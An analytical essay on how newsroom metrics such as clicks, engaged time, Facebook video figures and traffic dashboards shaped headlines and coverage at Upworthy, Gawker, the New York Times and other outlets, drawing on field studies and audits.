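Upworthy's best-known early success came from a video of Zach Wahls, a young man with two mothers, speaking about his family. The video already had a million views under the title "Zach Wahls speaks about family". Staff reposted it as "Two Lesbians Raised a Baby And This Is What They Got", and it attracted about 17 million views. The repost helped make the curiosity gap famous, though it wasn't a controlled experiment. In MediaShift (2012), Koechley warned that the technique could fail if a headline was too vague for people to care about or so specific that they didn't need to click.

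The concreteness study by Aubin Le Quéré and Matias supports his view and shows how common each mistake was. On its concreteness scale from 0 to 5, "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" scores 1.62. The software's scores for whole headlines correlated fairly well (0.61) with the judgements of 176 volunteers.

- In the vaguest 8.7 per cent of tests, more concrete headlines won more clicks. At the vaguest extreme, the model predicts a click rate of 0.91 per cent for a more concrete headline and 0.86 per cent for a less concrete one.
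- In the most concrete 50.9 per cent of tests, less concrete headlines did better. At that extreme, the prediction is 1.17 per cent for the vaguer headline and 1.06 per cent for the more concrete one.
- In the remaining 40 per cent or so, concreteness made no detectable difference.

Vague headlines therefore got more clicks than concrete ones far more often than they got fewer, at least among people who had chosen to visit Upworthy. Those visitors may have liked vague headlines more than most people do.

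However, concreteness is an imperfect measure of how much a headline withholds. The headline about Wahls has concrete words, such as "lesbians" and "baby", but conceals what happened. Laboratorium's *The Simple Distinction That Will Completely Change How You Think About Upworthy* (2013) separates how such headlines explain why a story might be interesting, which respects the reader, from how they hide what the reader needs to decide whether to click. When a headline does both, an editor cannot tell from its click count which part worked.

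### What editors learned to write

Readers' clicks alone do not show what editors learned from the tests. If staff had learned everything the tests could teach them, they would have kept changing their headlines until no further change won more clicks. But in half the tests, less concrete headlines still had an advantage, so writers could have won more clicks with vaguer headlines. They also used slightly more positive words than negative ones (2.83 per cent of all words against 2.62), although negative words won more clicks.

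One reason may be that these effects were too small to detect in a single test. Detecting the 2.3 per cent benefit of a negative word would take about 1.9 million views of each headline, more than 500 times the average. Upworthy also presented itself as a source of positive news, and its staff may have resisted negative words on principle or preferred cheerful headlines.

Staff did learn from the company's pooled data. Abebe watched a colleague named Mordecai tell the curators that descriptive headlines were starting to beat curiosity-gap ones. By 2014, the data that had encouraged Upworthy's signature style was giving the company a reason to change it. Testing for clicks can correct a style that no longer gets them, but not one that still gets clicks while damaging readers' trust.

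The best evidence of what writers learned would come from their drafts. The archive's creators also released 78,232 packages that were never properly tested, including drafts that writers didn't submit and proposals that editors rejected. Comparing early drafts with later ones could show whether writers moved toward past winning headlines before visitors had a chance to click. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias acknowledge that such learning may have affected their results, because writers who had seen earlier tests might have stopped trying some kinds of headline.

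### Satisfaction, trust and fatigue

Well before Upworthy adopted attention minutes, staff knew that their numbers did not show what readers thought of a story. Hong Qu, who ran user experience, told Nieman Lab in 2012 that the company could count shares but could not really tell how people felt about a story or which side they took. Kaye Toal, the community manager, said it was hard to measure whether viral videos led to real-world action.

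The effect on trust is even harder to measure. The archive doesn't track individuals, so nobody can use it to find out whether people who clicked on a teasing headline were less likely to return. People who came to dislike the style and stayed away also dropped out of later tests, so the remaining participants would increasingly have been those who didn't mind it.

The tests could miss fatigue even among people who kept visiting. Suppose a teasing headline always gets 10 per cent more clicks than a plain one, but every week of teasing headlines makes visitors 1 per cent less likely to click on anything from the site. In each week's test, both groups of visitors are equally tired, so the teasing headline still wins by 10 per cent. After ten weeks, the site gets fewer clicks than if it had used plain headlines throughout (1.10 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.995), even though the editor chose the headline that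 got more clicks in every test.

Robertson and colleagues found that Upworthy's click rates fell as the site aged. Each one-standard-deviation increase in the site's age was associated with a drop of about 27 per cent in the odds of a click, after controlling for the wording they measured. A one-standard-deviation increase in negative words raised the odds by only 1.5 per cent. They suggest that the style worked best while it was new. Reader fatigue is a plausible explanation, but the tests did not randomise the site's age. Upworthy's audience and page layout also changed, and either change could have lowered click rates.

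Some people in the industry expected fatigue before these figures were available. *One Simple Trick Worked to Improve Headlines* (Dash, 2014) compared viral headlines to viruses so aggressive that their early success undermines their long-term survival. Anil Dash, whose company had Upworthy as a customer, found Upworthy's headlines interesting and useful, and expected the media to evolve toward something more sustainable.

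## Checking whether reading time was a better metric than clicks

In 2014 the leading candidate to replace clicks was engaged time, or how long a reader is active on a page. An auditor comparing the two metrics would look for stories on which they disagree, then find out which metric better reflects how well each story informed its readers. The auditor would also check that the software measures time correctly. After editors had spent some months trying to increase engaged time, the auditor would repeat the comparison, because the metric might stop being a good guide once people write stories to raise it.

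### Chartbeat's evidence

Most of the early evidence came from Chartbeat. Haile wrote in his Time essay that the company had examined 2 billion visits over a month and that 55 per cent of them had fewer than 15 seconds of activity. On article pages, one visitor in three was active for less than 15 seconds. A publisher that counted every click as a reader was considerably overstating its readership.

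Chartbeat also compared topics across 580,000 articles on 2,000 sites. Among heavily clicked topics with roughly equal traffic, readers spent about five times as long on the best as on the worst. In August 2013 the best included Obamacare, Edward Snowden and Syria, while the worst included generic terms such as "top", "best" and "biggest". In *A User Perspective on Time Spent*, Groot Kormelink and Costera Meijer cite a Swedish comparison in which news about public affairs made up 9 per cent of page views but 20 per cent of reading time. In both cases, reading time was the better metric for a newspaper that exists to inform people about public affairs. Some of the difference may be due to length, though, since an article about Syria probably has more words than a list.

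Ranking subjects by reading time instead of clicks did not always change the order. In early 2015 people argued online about whether a dress in a photograph was white and gold or blue and black. According to *Can Tony Haile save journalism by changing the metric?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2015), stories about the dress got more than five times as many clicks as stories about a court case on net neutrality, but only 2.5 times as much reading time. The average click on a net neutrality story therefore brought at least twice as much reading time, but the dress still ranked first by total time.

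Haile also reported that visitors who stayed for three minutes were twice as likely to return as those who stayed for one. This correlation may arise because people who already like a site both stay longer and come back more often.

Chartbeat sold the measure it was promoting. In September 2014 the Media Rating Council, which checks audience measurements for advertisers, approved the company's figures after a six-month audit, so publishers could use them to sell advertising by time. An audit like this checks whether the software measures attention properly, not whether attention indicates good journalism. Few advertisers switched to buying by time. For *The Rise of Attention Metrics*, Merritt interviewed people in the industry in 2017 and found that Chartbeat had stopped offering measurement for ad sales. The editor of Richmond.com, a mid-sized newspaper's site, told Merritt that page views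 were still the site's benchmark. A newsroom could therefore judge its stories by time while earning most of its money from page views.

### The dispute over sharing

In February 2014 Haile wrote on Twitter that Chartbeat had found "effectively no correlation between social shares and people actually reading". Some outlets took this to mean that people share stories without reading them. Josh Schwartz, Chartbeat's lead data scientist, told The Verge that by "social shares" Haile had meant tweets, although the company expected the same of Facebook shares. The Verge's *You’re not going to read this* also quotes him saying that heavily tweeted articles obviously got more traffic.

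NewsWhip's *Publishers can relax* (2014) challenged the broader interpretation of Haile's remark. NewsWhip sells data on sharing, so it too had a commercial interest in the answer. Schwartz told the company that he no longer had the original data, but that the finding concerned how deeply the average visitor read. NewsWhip used two invented stories to show that a widely shared story can have the same average reading time as another story but a much higher total. In its example, 200 people spend two minutes each on a report about a cement company's profits, for a total of 400 minutes, while 20,000 people spend two minutes each on a widely shared story about Justin Bieber, for a total of 40,000.

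Haile's essay in March made the narrower claim that, across 10,000 shared articles, Chartbeat had found no relationship between how often people shared an article and how much attention the average reader gave it. This is a good reason not to use shares as a measure of attention, but it leaves open whether shares are a fair guide to how many people a story reached and informed.

Chartbeat also couldn't tell whether individuals had read what they tweeted, because it did not link readers to their Twitter accounts. Upworthy and BuzzFeed had better data on this. Upworthy found one burst of sharing among people who had got about a quarter of the way through an item, and a bigger one among people who had finished. At BuzzFeed, most shares from computers came after more than three and a half minutes on the page, and most shares from phones came after more than two. Even so, Columbia Journalism Review's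 profile of Haile a year later stated that most people don't read the articles that get shared.

### How Upworthy counted attention minutes

Upworthy began building its own measure of reading time in autumn 2013. Existing tools often timed the gap between opening one page and opening the next, so they could count forgotten tabs as reading. Nieman Lab's *You won't believe Upworthy's new way of measuring audience engagement* (2014) reports that Google Analytics once put the average visit to Upworthy at 21 minutes, a figure the company itself thought was too high.

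Upworthy had other reasons too. Critics were calling its headlines clickbait, and Facebook, which supplied most of its traffic, was talking about favouring "quality" content. Digiday's *Upworthy combats clickbait critics with attention data* describes the new figures as an answer to both. Upworthy ran no display advertising at the time, so losing page views would have hurt it less than it would have hurt most publishers.

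Upworthy's *Implementing Attention Minutes, Part 1* gives the rule that the software applied from moment to moment:

attention = (page in focus AND reader active in the last 5 seconds) OR video playing

A page is in focus when the reader is using that browser window. Activity means clicking, scrolling, moving the mouse or touching the screen. Someone who opens a page, scrolls three seconds later and then does nothing is counted as reading for eight seconds, because the count stops five seconds after the last activity. That limit fits Chartbeat's lab studies, in which about 5,000 people were asked to read an article and scrolled or moved the mouse at least every five seconds.

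The last part of the rule favored Upworthy, which mostly published videos. Under the published formula, a playing video still counts if the viewer has moved to another window. Pew Research Center (2016) used a tool that ended a session after 5.5 seconds without activity, even if a video was playing. A viewer who started a five-minute video and sat still could count for 300 seconds under Upworthy's rule and about six under the other, so comparing publishers that used different tools would be misleading.

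Upworthy tracked the total attention each item received, which equals the number of visitors multiplied by the average time they stayed. A teasing headline can raise this total while disappointing people. If it doubles the number of visitors and cuts the average stay from three minutes to two, total attention goes up by a third. Digiday repeated the company's argument that its teasing headlines were unlikely to be tricks because viewers had spent 14.2 million minutes on those items, but that total doesn't show whether the headlines disappointed people.

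### What happened at Upworthy

The best figures on what happened after Upworthy adopted attention minutes in 2014 come from 2015. AdExchanger's *Upworthy’s Original Content Pays Off* reports that the share of visitors who stayed active for at least 15 seconds rose from 71 per cent in March to 80 per cent in November. Monthly unique visitors fell from 16.7 million in March to around 13 million in May and June, then rose to 20.9 million in November. Upworthy had nearly 50 million a month when it announced the metric, before it lost much of its Facebook traffic.

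These figures can't show that measuring time improved the site, because its editorial policy changed too. Upworthy had hired an editorial director, Amy O'Leary, in January 2015. She moved the staff from repackaging other people's material to producing their own, and in March she clamped down on clickbait. The calmer headlines could account for the whole rise in the percentage even if no story got better. Suppose that 71 of every 100 visitors stay and 29 leave early. If a plainer headline puts off 11 of the 29, then 71 of the remaining 89 stay, which is about 80 per cent. Pariser gave a similar explanation, saying that people now came "because they want to read the story". It would still be an improvement if fewer people wasted a click, but we would still know little about what the others learned.

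### What reading time misses

Longer stories take longer to read, so average time favours features over short news items. Mark W. Smith, an editor at The Washington Post, told Merritt, "It is not our business to tie readers to their chairs", and said the paper should not treat an efficient piece with little engaged time as a failure.

The problem is worst when a reader needs one fact. If an article about an election gives the polling hours in its first sentence, the reader can leave satisfied after five seconds. An article that hides them in the ninth paragraph will score better on reading time. Judging stories by reading time therefore gives writers a reason to delay facts in the article, much as judging headlines by clicks gave them a reason to leave facts out of the headline.

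Confusion and outrage can also raise reading time. A reader who goes over a badly written paragraph three times keeps scrolling, and so does one who is too angry to leave. The software records the same movements for them as for someone who is learning something.

Groot Kormelink and Costera Meijer studied Dutch news users and saw several ways reading time could mislead. One woman moved through an article with her finger on the mouse while watching a television series, so all of that time would have counted even though her attention was divided. A man took ten seconds to skim a long article that interested him and save it to another app. Practised readers often made short visits because they knew how to find what was new and skip the rest. The studies were small and qualitative, so they don't show how common any of this is.

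People disagreed about how easily publishers could exploit the metric. Myles Tanzer of BuzzFeed predicted in June 2014 that writers would be "quick to game the system". Ed Urgola, Upworthy's head of marketing, replied that attention-based metrics were hard to ignore and even harder to manipulate, according to *Why you should pay attention to Upworthy measuring engagement in ‘attention minutes’* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2014).

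YouTube's experience supports Tanzer, at least in part. The company switched from counting views to watch time in 2012, and its *Why We Focus on Watch Time* already warned video makers against dragging out their videos. Fortune (2019) reported that in 2016 YouTube changed its recommendations to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauged partly with viewer surveys. More recently, a YouTube director told PPC Land, a marketing news site, that the company did not want to assume all watch time was valuable, because a viewer may keep watching for a payoff that never comes.

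### Facebook's faulty video figures

A metric can also be wrong because someone miscalculated it. In September 2016 Facebook admitted that for about two years it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos. *Facebook Facing Class Action Over 'Miscalculated' Video Views Metrics* quotes the company's admission that it had divided total viewing time by the number of views that lasted at least three seconds, when it should have divided by the number of people who played the video.

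The error was largest for the videos that people skipped most. Two invented videos show the effect:

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| People who play it | 100 | 100 |
| Leave after 1 second | 40 | 80 |
| Watch for 20 seconds | 60 | 20 |
| True average | 12.4 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Average by Facebook's formula | 20.7 seconds | 24.0 seconds |

Video B scores higher than video A under the faulty formula, although twice as many people skipped B. A publisher who chose between them by this score would have wrongly made more videos like B.

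Facebook told some advertisers that the error had inflated viewing times by 60 to 80 per cent (Los Angeles Times, 2019, *Facebook's bogus video claims just cost it $40 million*). Advertisers who sued said the inflation was 150 to 900 per cent. If each person played a video once, Facebook's range implies that about 38 to 44 per cent of plays lasted less than three seconds, and the advertisers' range implies 60 to 90 per cent. The advertisers also accused Facebook of keeping quiet about the problem for more than a year (Meyer, 2018, *Facebook Admitted That It Was Inflating Video Metrics*). Facebook said it had corrected and announced the error promptly. In 2019 it agreed to pay $40 million to settle the case, but still considered it "without merit" (Fortune, 2019).

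Observers disagree about how much this error affected newsrooms. Media companies used the figure to show their videos' value, and many shifted money and staff from writing to video. Nieman Lab argued that the faulty data contributed to these "pivots to video" and the layoffs that followed, because publishers trusted Facebook's numbers over their own. This is plausible, but Facebook executives were also promoting video heavily at industry events, and publishers might have followed their advice even without the error. Determining how much the error contributed would require publishers' records of why they made the change.

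Reading time had a similar fault. Facebook disclosed in *An Update on Metrics and Reporting* (2016) that it had overstated time spent on Instant Articles, which publishers posted directly to Facebook, by 7 to 8 per cent since August 2015. It had also calculated one figure for 28-day reach by adding up the daily totals, so a person who saw a publisher's posts on ten days counted as ten people. The correct figure was 55 per cent lower on average. Moat, an outside measurement company, found that Facebook had also undercounted people who watched videos to the end.

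### Judging subscriptions and other replacements

As publishers turned to subscriptions, researchers could compare reading time with whether people kept paying. The Medill Local News Initiative, a project at Northwestern University, analysed data from newspapers in Chicago, Indianapolis and San Francisco. Its *Medill Study Identifies ‘Paradigm Shift’ in How Local News Serves Readers* (2019) reports that frequent visits best predicted whether a subscriber stayed. People who read many stories thoroughly were no more likely to stay than people who skimmed. The initiative's *Are news outlets using the wrong metrics to assess sites’ success?* (2023) reports a later analysis of 106 outlets, which found that among subscribers who visited equally often, more page views and time spent could be associated with more cancellations.

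Medill's finding conflicts less with Chartbeat's finding about return visits than it seems to. Chartbeat studied visitors in general, whereas Medill studied existing subscribers. If reading at length helps people form a habit of visiting, comparing subscribers who visit equally often will hide that benefit.

An editor can put any proposed metric, including subscriptions, through the same checks:

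- Can an outsider recalculate it from the original records? Subscriptions do well here, because each one leaves a payment to trace.
- Does it rise when readers learn more? An editor could find out by questioning a sample of readers about what they had read. Medill's results connect subscriptions with habit and local coverage, but not with knowledge.
- How soon does it fall when the journalism gets worse? Clicks respond within minutes. A subscriber who has stopped reading may go on paying for months.
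- What is the cheapest way to raise it? Padding raises reading time, and steep discounts raise subscriptions, at least until the discounts end. More coverage of whatever keeps people paying may work too. The Chicago Tribune once gave its sports teams an off-season but came to cover the Bears and Cubs almost every day of the year.
- Whom does it leave out? Subscriptions leave out everyone who doesn't pay. In 2023 Larry DeGaris, who directed the research centre behind the Medill analysis, described total readership falling while subscriptions grew, and argued that readership was no longer the number to watch. That makes sense for a publisher's finances, but a newspaper that exists to inform its whole city would be reaching fewer of the people it is meant to serve.

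## Observing how live dashboards changed editors' decisions

Traffic logs and test results record what readers did, but a metric changes a newspaper only when somebody acts on it. An auditor therefore also has to find out what editors did in response. Asking them is useful as a start, but watching them work is better. Angèle Christin spent more than 400 hours observing six online publications in the United States and France. In *When it comes to chasing clicks, journalists say one thing* (2014), she reports that many writers claimed not to care about page views, yet almost always checked whether they were on the list of the ten most-read articles. Editors at these publications used live traffic figures to move stories around the homepage and to make headlines more appealing.

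Observation also has limits because a researcher can visit only a few newsrooms and people may behave differently when watched. Petre gives the most detailed account of Chartbeat's dashboard, but her access differed at each of her three sites.

| Organisation | Period | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chartbeat | August 2013 to January 2014 | Observation in its offices, 22 interviews with 16 employees |
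| Gawker Media | February to July 2014 | 30 interviews, five days following two sites' group chats, some staff meetings, internal memos |
| The New York Times | 2011 to 2015 | 23 interviews with 20 staff |

Chartbeat insisted on reviewing quotations. It removed two of the 29 that Petre submitted and cut a line or phrase from three more. Petre says these changes did not substantially affect her findings. She could not observe the newsroom at the Times, so that part of her account depends on what staff told her.

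### What Chartbeat put on the screen

The dashboard's best-known feature was a speedometer-like dial showing how many people were on the site from second to second. Near the dial, the dashboard showed engaged time, the share of visitors who went on to a second page, and a breakdown of visitors by how often they came. Chartbeat promoted these additional figures as rewards for good journalism, but many users mostly watched the dial. One employee admitted to Petre that editors found the product addictive because they constantly worried about traffic.

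Chartbeat had the technology to recommend which stories to write and where to put them, but chose not to because it feared offending journalists. Its employees often told a story about a competitor, Visual Revenue, whose software did make recommendations. In 2013 the digital editor of The Sun, a British tabloid, recalled that the software had recommended putting a story about Katy Perry above the election of a new pope. He overruled it. Chartbeat's staff took the story as a warning, and in meetings they assured editors that the data confirmed what the editors already knew.

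Chartbeat's display was not neutral, even though it included no recommendations. It marked each article green, yellow or red by comparing its clicks per minute with those of earlier articles in the same position at a similar time, and the colours did not account for the story's importance. A red mark on the lead story gave the editor a reason to move it, though not an instruction to do so.

Chartbeat employees also softened bad news, because discouraged customers might cancel. Some small publishers gave up before their free trial ended. At one training session, a graph showed that very few of the customer's visitors went on to a second page. The Chartbeat employee said this wasn't really bad, because the first page had so much to look at. That may have been true, but Chartbeat had a reason to reassure its customers, which made it a poor source of warnings about drift.

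Chartbeat did the opposite with good news. Each customer paid for a maximum number of simultaneous visitors, and when a site exceeded that limit, the dial stayed at the maximum without showing the excess. This "broken" dial encouraged customers to buy a higher limit, but it also pleased them. One customer said that when her site was near its limit, she and her colleagues imagined an audience more than twice as large. Petre found Chartbeat's measurements rigorous and its staff sincere about supporting good journalism, but she argues that the company designed the display to produce feelings as well as to inform. Upworthy, by contrast, had decided that detailed figures distracted its curators, so it replaced the figures with labels.

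### Rewards at Gawker, restrictions at the Times

The Big Board, a screen in Gawker's office, ranked posts by how many people were reading them at that moment. Shortly before Petre arrived, the company added a public leaderboard that ranked writers by the unique visitors they had brought in over the previous 30 days, with green arrows for writers who were rising and red arrows for those who were falling.

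Gawker tied bonuses and job security to traffic. Each of its sites had a monthly growth target, and a site that beat its target by a given percentage received that percentage of its monthly budget as a bonus, up to 20 per cent. Because the company set targets from recent traffic, a good month made later targets harder. It also calculated each writer's salary per 1,000 unique visitors and expected the figure to stay at or below $20. A writer paid $5,000 a month therefore had to bring in at least 250,000 unique visitors in that time. Writers who missed the standard for long risked losing their jobs.

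Petre found that these pressures changed what people published. Writers returned to subjects that had done well before, such as angry letters and friendships between animals of different species. When a short post about the end of a television series did unexpectedly well, the site's editor ordered another for the morning after the finale, telling the writer, "I don't care what you write, but you need to cover it." Writers also posted as often as they could, because nobody could predict which post would do well. One writer compared this to buying more lottery tickets and said it left no time for longer reported features.

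Even so, staff said they had unusual freedom. They could write in their own voice about whatever they liked, as long as the traffic held up, and some who left for traditional publishers came back. An auditor should be careful with surveys that ask journalists whether they feel independent, because Gawker's staff could honestly have said yes while traffic numbers were shaping what they wrote.

At the Times, most editors could see Chartbeat and most reporters could not. Some staff feared that reporters would start writing about subjects like Angelina Jolie, but Petre thinks the fear that they would misinterpret the data mattered more. Editors worried that reporters would use the figures to challenge editorial decisions. One complained that reporters demanded a place on the homepage whenever a story topped the most-emailed list.

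The same editor was happy to use numbers selectively. He would tell reporters how many thousands of people had been reading their story at nine in the morning, to persuade them that the homepage mattered. Another editor had assigned three reporters to a World Series game, two for the printed paper and one for a blog. The blogger was unhappy, so the editor asked an analyst for figures showing that the blog would reach more people. In both cases the editor had already made the decision and used the data to defend it. Metrics used this way have little influence on which stories editors choose, but they also can't correct a bad choice.

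The Times had an older metric, the number of a journalist's stories that made the front page of the printed paper. A journalist who had worked only online said her annual review mentioned nothing else. The count depended on editors' judgement of importance, so it was closer to the paper's purpose than clicks were, but it left out everything she had been hired to do.

### The same software in New York and Paris

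Christin later compared a newsroom in New York with one in Paris, both using the same software. Stanford News' *What this Stanford scholar learned about clickbait will surprise you* (2018) reports that she found the French journalists followed their clicks much more closely, even though the French state heavily subsidises the press. They saw clicks as a sign of their influence on public debate, while the Americans treated metrics as a technical game, separate from their professional identity.

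According to a summary by The Society Pages, the American editors relied heavily on traffic numbers and often set traffic goals, while the French editors gave the numbers less weight and sometimes described them as a threat to journalistic integrity. Some of the French writers, however, said that high or low numbers affected their mood or their reporting decisions.

The comparison shows that the same software can have different effects in different newsrooms. It covers only one newsroom in each country, so it can't establish that nationality made the difference. Christin's wider fieldwork suggests other possible reasons, including a site's finances, its age, its managers and whether its staff came from print.

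Journalists could also be interested in clicks and still refuse targets for them. In *Making Peace with Metrics*, Christin and Petre (2020) describe a Paris web magazine, which they call LaPlace, that a larger media group had bought in 2011. In December 2012 its editors sent staff an email headed "the battle for the audience", and a second email announced monthly traffic reports and individual meetings about goals. The staff replied that they wanted to help increase the audience but refused to work to numerical targets. Most of them eventually left. LaPlace had fifteen full-time journalists in 2014 and four in 2018.

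A similar dispute ended faster at Deadspin, the sports site that had belonged to Gawker Media. In 2019 its new owners wanted page views to quadruple and told staff to stick to sport. The entire editorial staff resigned within days of the acting editor's dismissal, and traffic collapsed. Christin and Petre blame managers for linking metrics to money without connecting them to anything journalists valued. That may be right, but both sites also had new owners, and Deadspin's staff were defending their freedom to write about other subjects. Those subjects had been popular, so the rule may not even have helped the owners reach their page-view target.

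### Incentives, surrogation and value capture

The same behaviour in a newsroom can have different causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. The simplest cause is that staff do what their employer rewards. Gawker required writers to reply to readers' comments on at least 80 per cent of their posts. Some told Petre that they met this target, without having come to value it, by typing "great point!" or something equally empty.

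*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) defines surrogation as acting as though a measure were the thing it is supposed to represent. In two experiments, the paper found surrogation most common when people's pay depended on a single measure of a strategy, and less common when pay depended on several. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found that people who helped to choose the strategy were less prone to it. One reason for surrogation may be that numbers are easier to grasp than purposes. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* reports that phrases naming a measure produced brain activity closer to the response to concrete words than phrases naming a strategy did.

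Value capture is a change in what people want. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) says it happens when someone with rich or still-forming values takes on a simplified version from outside, without adapting it, and lets it dominate their decisions. Nguyen's main example is a ranking of American law schools. Administrators were responding to incentives when they pursued a higher rank, because donations and applications fell if they didn't. But many applicants came to want the highest-ranked school that would take them, letting the ranking settle a question about their own lives that they might otherwise have thought through.

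Nguyen also describes a partial form, application capture, in which people still describe their values in the old terms but use the metric to judge each piece of work. An editor might still say that the purpose is to inform readers, but check a story's traffic to decide whether it did. In practice, this is hard to tell apart from surrogation. Using a proxy is not capture if people regularly ask whether it still serves their purpose and drop it when it doesn't.

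For a writer who pursues unique visitors, the three explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What the writer wants | What should change the writer's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | The bonus, or to keep the job | Removing the reward |
| Surrogation | Good journalism, which the writer takes traffic to measure | Seeing that popular stories can inform readers badly |
| Value capture | High traffic | Reconsidering the goal itself |

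Incentives can explain most of what Gawker's writers did. They posted often and repeated past successes in a company that paid for traffic and dismissed people who didn't attract it. Their feelings are harder to explain this way. One site's editor said of periods when traffic was average, "I feel like I'm not good at my job". Another, worn down by hostile readers, kept screenshots of record traffic as proof of her ability. Both used traffic to judge their own competence, which fits surrogation or application capture, although fear of dismissal could produce some of the same feelings.

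Full value capture describes Gawker poorly, because its editors still cared about things other than traffic. One site editor talked about long, beautiful pieces that drew only 10,000 visitors in a day and said, "I wouldn't change it", while worrying about how to make up the traffic. Someone whose only goal was traffic would have stopped running them. In 2012 the editor of Gawker.com had also tried assigning one writer a day to chase traffic so that the others could work on more substantial stories, which was a deliberate use of the proxy to support other goals.

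The Paris writers are better evidence of surrogation. They faced less commercial pressure than the Americans and treated clicks as a sign of influence on public debate. But the number of people who open an article shows little about whether it influenced anyone. Their colleagues at LaPlace, who rejected traffic targets as a loss of the site's identity, had clearly not let the numbers dominate.

A better test would be to remove the reward and see whether the behaviour continued. Gawker nearly ran this test in early 2015, when Denton replaced the traffic chart on the office wall with a display of the best stories, chosen by a group of senior editors who would also decide the bonuses. Petre finished her report too soon to observe the results, and she was sceptical because Denton had promised something similar in 2012 and then introduced the leaderboard. Some site editors doubted that the group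 could judge their subjects fairly. The editor in charge suspected that a few of them privately trusted the traffic more.

### Whether clicks moved stories

Fieldwork shows that editors sometimes moved stories because of clicks, but not how often or how far. Measuring this is difficult because a story at the top of the homepage gets more clicks for being there, so a researcher needs to record clicks and positions repeatedly. If two stories are equally prominent at nine o'clock and one gets more clicks, the researcher can check whether it is higher on the page at ten. Fresh developments in a story could also bring it both more clicks and a higher position, so the researcher would have to account for them.

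Petre noted widespread speculation that metrics pushed newsrooms toward lighter stories, but few people had systematically studied the effect of metrics on content when she was writing. She called for such studies and named a time-lagged study of clicks and placement by Lee, Lewis and Powers as one of a couple that already existed.

There is also evidence that editors did not simply follow clicks. Christin and Petre cite research published by Boczkowski and Mitchelstein in 2013 that found a persistent gap between the stories readers clicked on most and those that news sites displayed most prominently. If editors had sorted their homepages by traffic, the gap would have disappeared. For example, one homepage editor in New York said he would not put his magazine's enormously popular advice column at the top of the page because people didn't need it to be informed citizens. But a gap at one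 moment does not rule out gradual drift, because a gap would remain even if editors had moved halfway toward readers' preferences.

### Crime reporters who were already popular

Crime reporting offers a different way to test whether journalists dislike metrics only because the numbers threaten the work they prefer. Crime stories tend to be popular whether or not anyone is trying to raise traffic, so if that were the only reason, crime reporters should have little to complain about. For *Clickbait Crime News?*, Ben-Menachem (2026) interviewed 58 crime journalists (48 reporters and ten editors) from 40 newsrooms in 24 American states between 2022 and 2024. The interviews averaged about 100 minutes.

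Many of the journalists remembered punitive systems from the page-view years. One newspaper laid off a quarter of its newsroom in 2012 to create jobs in audience engagement, then tied raises and bonuses to targets that included an average of three posts a day. In 2014 a reporter's video of a police officer dancing in the street went viral, and every year afterwards the paper required someone to find another dancing officer. An editor recalled a screen at a former workplace, known to staff as the Hunger Games board, where each reporter's box grew or shrank with their share of the site's traffic that minute.

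Crime reporters often escaped the worst of this pressure. One court reporter, whose paper tied pay to page views, said colleagues had compromised their integrity to get them. He never had to, because his beat drew readers anyway. But he and many others objected to letting traffic determine what counted as good journalism, even when their own stories did well by that measure.

Editors made that refusal easier by acting as buffers. One explained that her managers gave her traffic goals for each reporter, but that telling a reporter to bring in 200,000 clicks a month would never go well. Instead, she looked for assignments that would both attract clicks and interest the reporter, and discussed them as stories rather than as ways to meet a traffic goal. This makes interviews with reporters harder to rely on in an audit, because a reporter can truthfully say that she never thinks about metrics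 while her editor uses them to decide what she covers.

Ben-Menachem went back through the transcripts and counted four ways of dealing with metrics. About half of the reporters used more than one.

| Response | Interviews in which it appeared |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the numbers | 24 |
| Rejecting them in favour of professional judgement | 21 |
| Making them part of normal practice | 18 |
| Citing them only when they helped | 12 |

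People who used metrics in their work often rejected them on other occasions, so using a dashboard carefully did not mean always following it. One court reporter, for example, praised an editor for letting reporters work with specialists on search-friendly headlines. He thought a newspaper failed the public if it wrote long city budget stories that nobody read.

Metrics changed coverage in these newsrooms, sometimes by reducing crime news. Editors used low traffic to justify cutting reports on car crashes, robberies, missing people and non-fatal shootings. At one paper, an editor ended the court beat after finding that its two stories a week together drew about 1,500 views. At $5 per thousand views, Examiner.com's rate for an ordinary display ad, those stories would earn $7.50 a week from each ad slot. The reporter moved to a grant-funded beat on Black equity. In another newsroom, a charter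 school story replaced one about police brutality on the front page because it had more readers online.

Following audience metrics could also improve the journalism. Heavy traffic on a story about a girl killed by her father led one newsroom to keep investigating, and its editor said they would never otherwise have found what they did. When many papers shifted their focus from page views to subscriptions, editors found that routine crime reports brought in few subscribers, while the deeper and more exclusive stories that reporters already respected brought in more.

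These accounts come from a quarter of the 229 journalists Ben-Menachem approached. They are retrospective, so the journalists may have remembered themselves as more principled than they were. The study also provides little evidence about education or local government reporters, whose stories usually draw fewer readers and who may have had less room to resist.

### When the dashboard changed editing

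The clearest comparison comes from inside the Times. For most printed stories, editors and reporters rejected making assignments by predicted traffic. But for blogs and interactive features, which existed only online, traffic was a major consideration in deciding what to create, expand or cut. One reporter described staff estimating whether a complex feature would draw enough readers to justify the hours needed to build it. Both groups worked for the same owners and under the same name, but the print staff could also judge success by whether a story made the front page, while the online teams had no alternative to traffic with similar prestige.

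A standard other than traffic could shape coverage only if someone had the power to enforce it. Several crime editors kept covering jails and prisons although few people read the stories. One of them could do this because his desk had the best traffic in his newsroom. At another paper, a managing editor dismissed the subject by saying that people didn't care about prisoners, and a reporter who disagreed could do nothing about it.

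Live dashboards seem to have affected headlines and homepage positions fairly widely, since these are quick to change and easy to reverse. The choice of subjects changed most where missing a target meant that people could lose money or a job, as at Gawker, or that a beat could lose its place in the budget. The main exception is Paris, where some writers let clicks influence their reporting without much pressure from editors.

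Nobody assigned dashboards or bonuses to newsrooms at random, and Gawker attracted competitive people who might have chased traffic anywhere. The comparisons are still consistent enough to guide an auditor. An auditor would learn more by finding out what happened to the last desk that missed its target than by checking which software that desk used.

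## Tracing Facebook's part in the rise and fall of clickbait

Facebook decided how many people saw the headlines that Upworthy's staff chose. In late 2013, more than half of the site's referrals came from Facebook, according to Poynter. Facebook ranked posts partly by clicks, which it used as a proxy metric, so publishers made clicks their target.

### Salmon's formula

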